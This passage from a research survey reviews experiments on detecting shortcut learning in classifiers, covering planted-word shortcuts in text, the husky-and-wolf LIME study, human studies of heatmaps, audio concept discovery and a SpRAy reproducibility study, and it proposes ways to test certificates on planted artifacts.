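Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, ran a similar experiment on text, using two collections of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments labeled as toxic or not. They invented words that did not occur in the data and planted three kinds of shortcut:

- *Single token*: one invented word means label 0 and another means label 1.
- *Token in context*: the same words determine the label only if a third invented word is also present.
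- *Ordered pair*: both words appear, and whichever comes first determines the label.

They enlarged each dataset by 20% by adding examples that contained the shortcut. For shortcuts that need two words, they also scattered single invented words through ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that one word alone would not reliably predict the label.

To confirm that models relied on the shortcut, the researchers built test sets in which only the shortcut predicted the label. Models trained with the shortcut were at least 99.7% accurate on these sets, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by no more than 0.6 points on average, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the shortcut.

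They then checked how many of the shortcut's words each attribution method ranked at the top. The table gives this precision on short film reviews for BERT and an LSTM (an older design that reads text one word at a time). The three figures in each set are for single-token, token-in-context and ordered-pair shortcuts, in that order.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.95, 0.50, 0.51 |
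| Gradient times input | 0.29, 0.58, 0.31 | 1.00, 0.76, 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, masked-word baseline | 0.71, 0.58, 0.71 | 1.00, 0.87, 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98, 0.88, 0.77 | 1.00, 0.84, 0.85 |

No method was reliable throughout. The simplest, which scores each word by the length of its gradient vector, was nearly perfect for BERT. For the LSTM, it found planted shortcuts of a single word but only about half of the words in two-word shortcuts. In the toxic comments, a reader would have had to go through the 26 top-ranked words on average to find both words of the token-in-context shortcut.

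Small technical choices mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient vectors instead of taking their length cut precision on single tokens from 0.99 to about 0.4. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another group found single-word shortcuts only 12% to 13% of the time. The results from Bastings and colleagues come from one training run per model, so small differences in the table may not be meaningful.

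Unlike even a perfect ranking, certificates would show whether an invented word and its context word were each enough for the model's prediction alone or only as a pair.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known human test of shortcut detection comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, with snow in every wolf photograph and no husky photograph. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

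Participants first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. At first, more than a third of the participants trusted the classifier, and just under half mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations, almost all identified snow as the cue, and trust fell substantially.

The task was easier than most real audits. Both mistakes suggested that the classifier was relying on snow, and nearly half the participants had thought of this without seeing an explanation. The same people judged the same classifier twice, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the pictures.

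Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, avoided the second problem by giving each participant only one kind of explanation. Their experiments tested whether 1,150 people could predict a model's answers. During training, participants saw images, the model's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted the model's answers for new images. The researchers left out the heatmaps at this stage because a heatmap that gave away the answer would have let participants score perfectly without learning how the model worked.

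The experiments used three tasks: a husky and wolf classifier that relied on the background, a leaf classifier whose cues non-experts don't know, and an ImageNet classifier shown with images, half of which it had misclassified. One control group saw heatmaps unrelated to the model. *Utility* is a group's accuracy divided by that of people who saw no heatmaps, averaged over three sessions.

| Heatmaps during training | Husky and wolf, accuracy in last session | Utility, husky and wolf | Utility, leaves | Utility, ImageNet |
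|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unrelated to the model | 61.4% | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 73.3% | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 67.9% | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2% | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 78.1% | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Some heatmaps clearly helped people learn that the husky and wolf classifier used the background. Grad-CAM, which produces coarse heatmaps, was the most useful method there. It was the least useful on ImageNet, where people did no better with any method than without heatmaps. Snow and grass cover large areas and are easy to name, so a coarse heatmap is enough to reveal them. A small tag or a slight blur would be a harder test.

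Colin and colleagues also found that the usual measures of faithfulness, such as how much removing the most important pixels lowers a model's score, did not predict which heatmaps would help people. This matters for certificates too, because a guarantee of sufficiency concerns only the model.

Other experiments were less encouraging. Colin and colleagues describe one on synthetic images in which participants had to say which features influenced a biased classifier. They did no better with concepts or counterfactual images than with no explanation. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large study by Nguyen and colleagues in which heatmaps helped people no more than a few similar training images did.

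Anchors are closer to certificates. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that anchors helped people predict a model's answers on new inputs more precisely and with less effort than linear explanations such as LIME's did. Their task was the same kind that Colin and colleagues used, but it did not test whether people notice an artifact.

### Finding and repairing shortcuts in 2026

One way to help people is to turn many explanations into a short list of words. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) did this for sound in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*. They selected recordings in which two sounds naturally occurred together, such as applause and laughter, rather than inserting artifacts. For each of five target sounds, they trained one classifier on recordings with the second sound and another on recordings without it.

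A shortcut counted as learned if the first classifier did significantly worse on recordings without the second sound. Four classifiers met this condition. Recall (the average of recall for the target sound and recall for all other sounds) fell from 0.94 to 0.87 for applause without laughter, and from 0.85 to 0.58 for liquids without female speech. The fifth did not need a ticking clock to recognise dogs, which made it a useful control.

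The audit works as follows:

1. Mask different combinations of short segments in a recording and estimate which segments matter most to the classifier.
2. Keep the most important 10% of the recording and silence the rest.
3. Have six audio-language models describe what remains.
4. Have a language model extract recurring concepts from the descriptions of 30 recordings per class.
5. Keep the concepts that came up with at least three of the six audio-language models.

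This named three of the four learned shortcuts: "laughter" for applause, "male speech" for cars, and "speaking" for liquids. For birds it gave only "continuous sound", which a person might or might not recognise as wind. It did not name the clock for dogs. It also produced some odd concepts, such as "explosion" for applause and "sneezing" for dogs.

None of the shortcut concepts appeared for the classifiers trained without the second sound. However, the design suggests that the researchers explained those classifiers with recordings that contained no laughter or speech. If so, the result is weak evidence against false alarms. The dog classifier is a better check, but it is only one case. The researchers also gave the shortened recordings to the captioning models and not back to the classifier, so they didn't test whether laughter alone was enough for the classifier to predict "applause".

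Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, are more pessimistic about finding shortcuts automatically. They tested SpRAy, which had found the source tag on horse photographs by clustering heatmaps. Their training sets were small, usually 800 images, and the misleading feature matched the label so closely that only eight images in a group contradicted it. The misleading features were background brightness in artificial images of squares, the opacity of a watermark on photographs of faces, a person's gender, the tint of tissue slides from different hospitals, and the size of ovarian follicles.

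SpRAy reliably sorted the images only for the squares and never produced usable groups for gender. In one test with faces, it put 30 images of people who weren't smiling in the bold-watermark group, but only 20% belonged there. The watermark was on every face and varied only in opacity, which makes it harder to find than a tag that is either there or not. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers drew the groups by hand after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the answer could have done the same.

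SpRAy also found patterns that nobody had planted. It grouped some tissue slides by a black bar across the image and some portraits by background colour. These patterns are inconvenient in an experiment with a known answer, but an auditor might want to know about them.

Delzer and Bender then compared five ways of repairing the models. Four of them require knowing which images contain the misleading feature. The fifth, counterfactual knowledge distillation, changes each image until the model's answer flips and has a teacher judge whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the method adds the changed image to the training data with its original label. This method had the highest average accuracy across groups in six of nine settings, even when the others had the correct group labels.

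| Data | Misleading feature | Before repair | After counterfactual distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | background brightness | 51.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiling faces, symmetric | watermark opacity | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair, symmetric | gender | 72.7% | 79.1% |
| Tissue slides, symmetric | tint | 55.3% | 78.7% |
| Tissue slides, asymmetric | tint | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| Ovarian follicles | follicle size | 72.5% | 83.9% |

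In the symmetric datasets, each class had its own version of the misleading feature in 98% of its images. In the asymmetric datasets, only one class was skewed this heavily toward one version.

Bender helped to develop the winning method, so an independent comparison would be useful. The teacher was a model trained on balanced data, which an auditor would not have. A human expert could replace this model, but would have to judge thousands of altered images.

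### Planting a shortcut to test certificates

None of these experiments tested sufficient input subsets, ReX or anchors on a planted shortcut. The closest experiments tested models that select their own evidence. Zhou and colleagues included such models in their study, and Chang and colleagues planted punctuation in film reviews.

Zhou and colleagues score selected features by precision, the share of the selection that lies in the artifact, and recall, the share of the artifact that the selection covers. This scoring would have to change for certificates, because low recall is not a fault in a certificate. If five pixels of a 500-pixel watermark are enough to determine the model's answer, a certificate made of those five has a precision of 100% and a recall of 1%.

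The choice of training data matters more. With random labels, the artifact is the only useful evidence, so under the strictest fill-in rule nearly every certificate for a marked image would have to include part of it, and almost any correct search would pass. The hand X-rays that Adebayo and colleagues used would be a harder test, because the tag and the bones may each be sufficient for "before puberty", and the order of deletion would then determine which one a search returns.

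An experimenter could therefore run each search on tagged X-rays of children who really are at that stage and of older patients whom the model misclassifies because of the tag. If the tag appears in the certificates for the older patients but rarely in those for the children, the search can find the shortcut but often leaves it out when the diagnosis is correct. Running the same search on normal models would measure false alarms.

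Blur would need a separate test, since a certificate could consist of a few blurred patches that look like ordinary background. The experimenter could also show human judges certificates without mentioning any artifact, and then ask them to predict the model's answer for an adult's hand with the tag in the corner.
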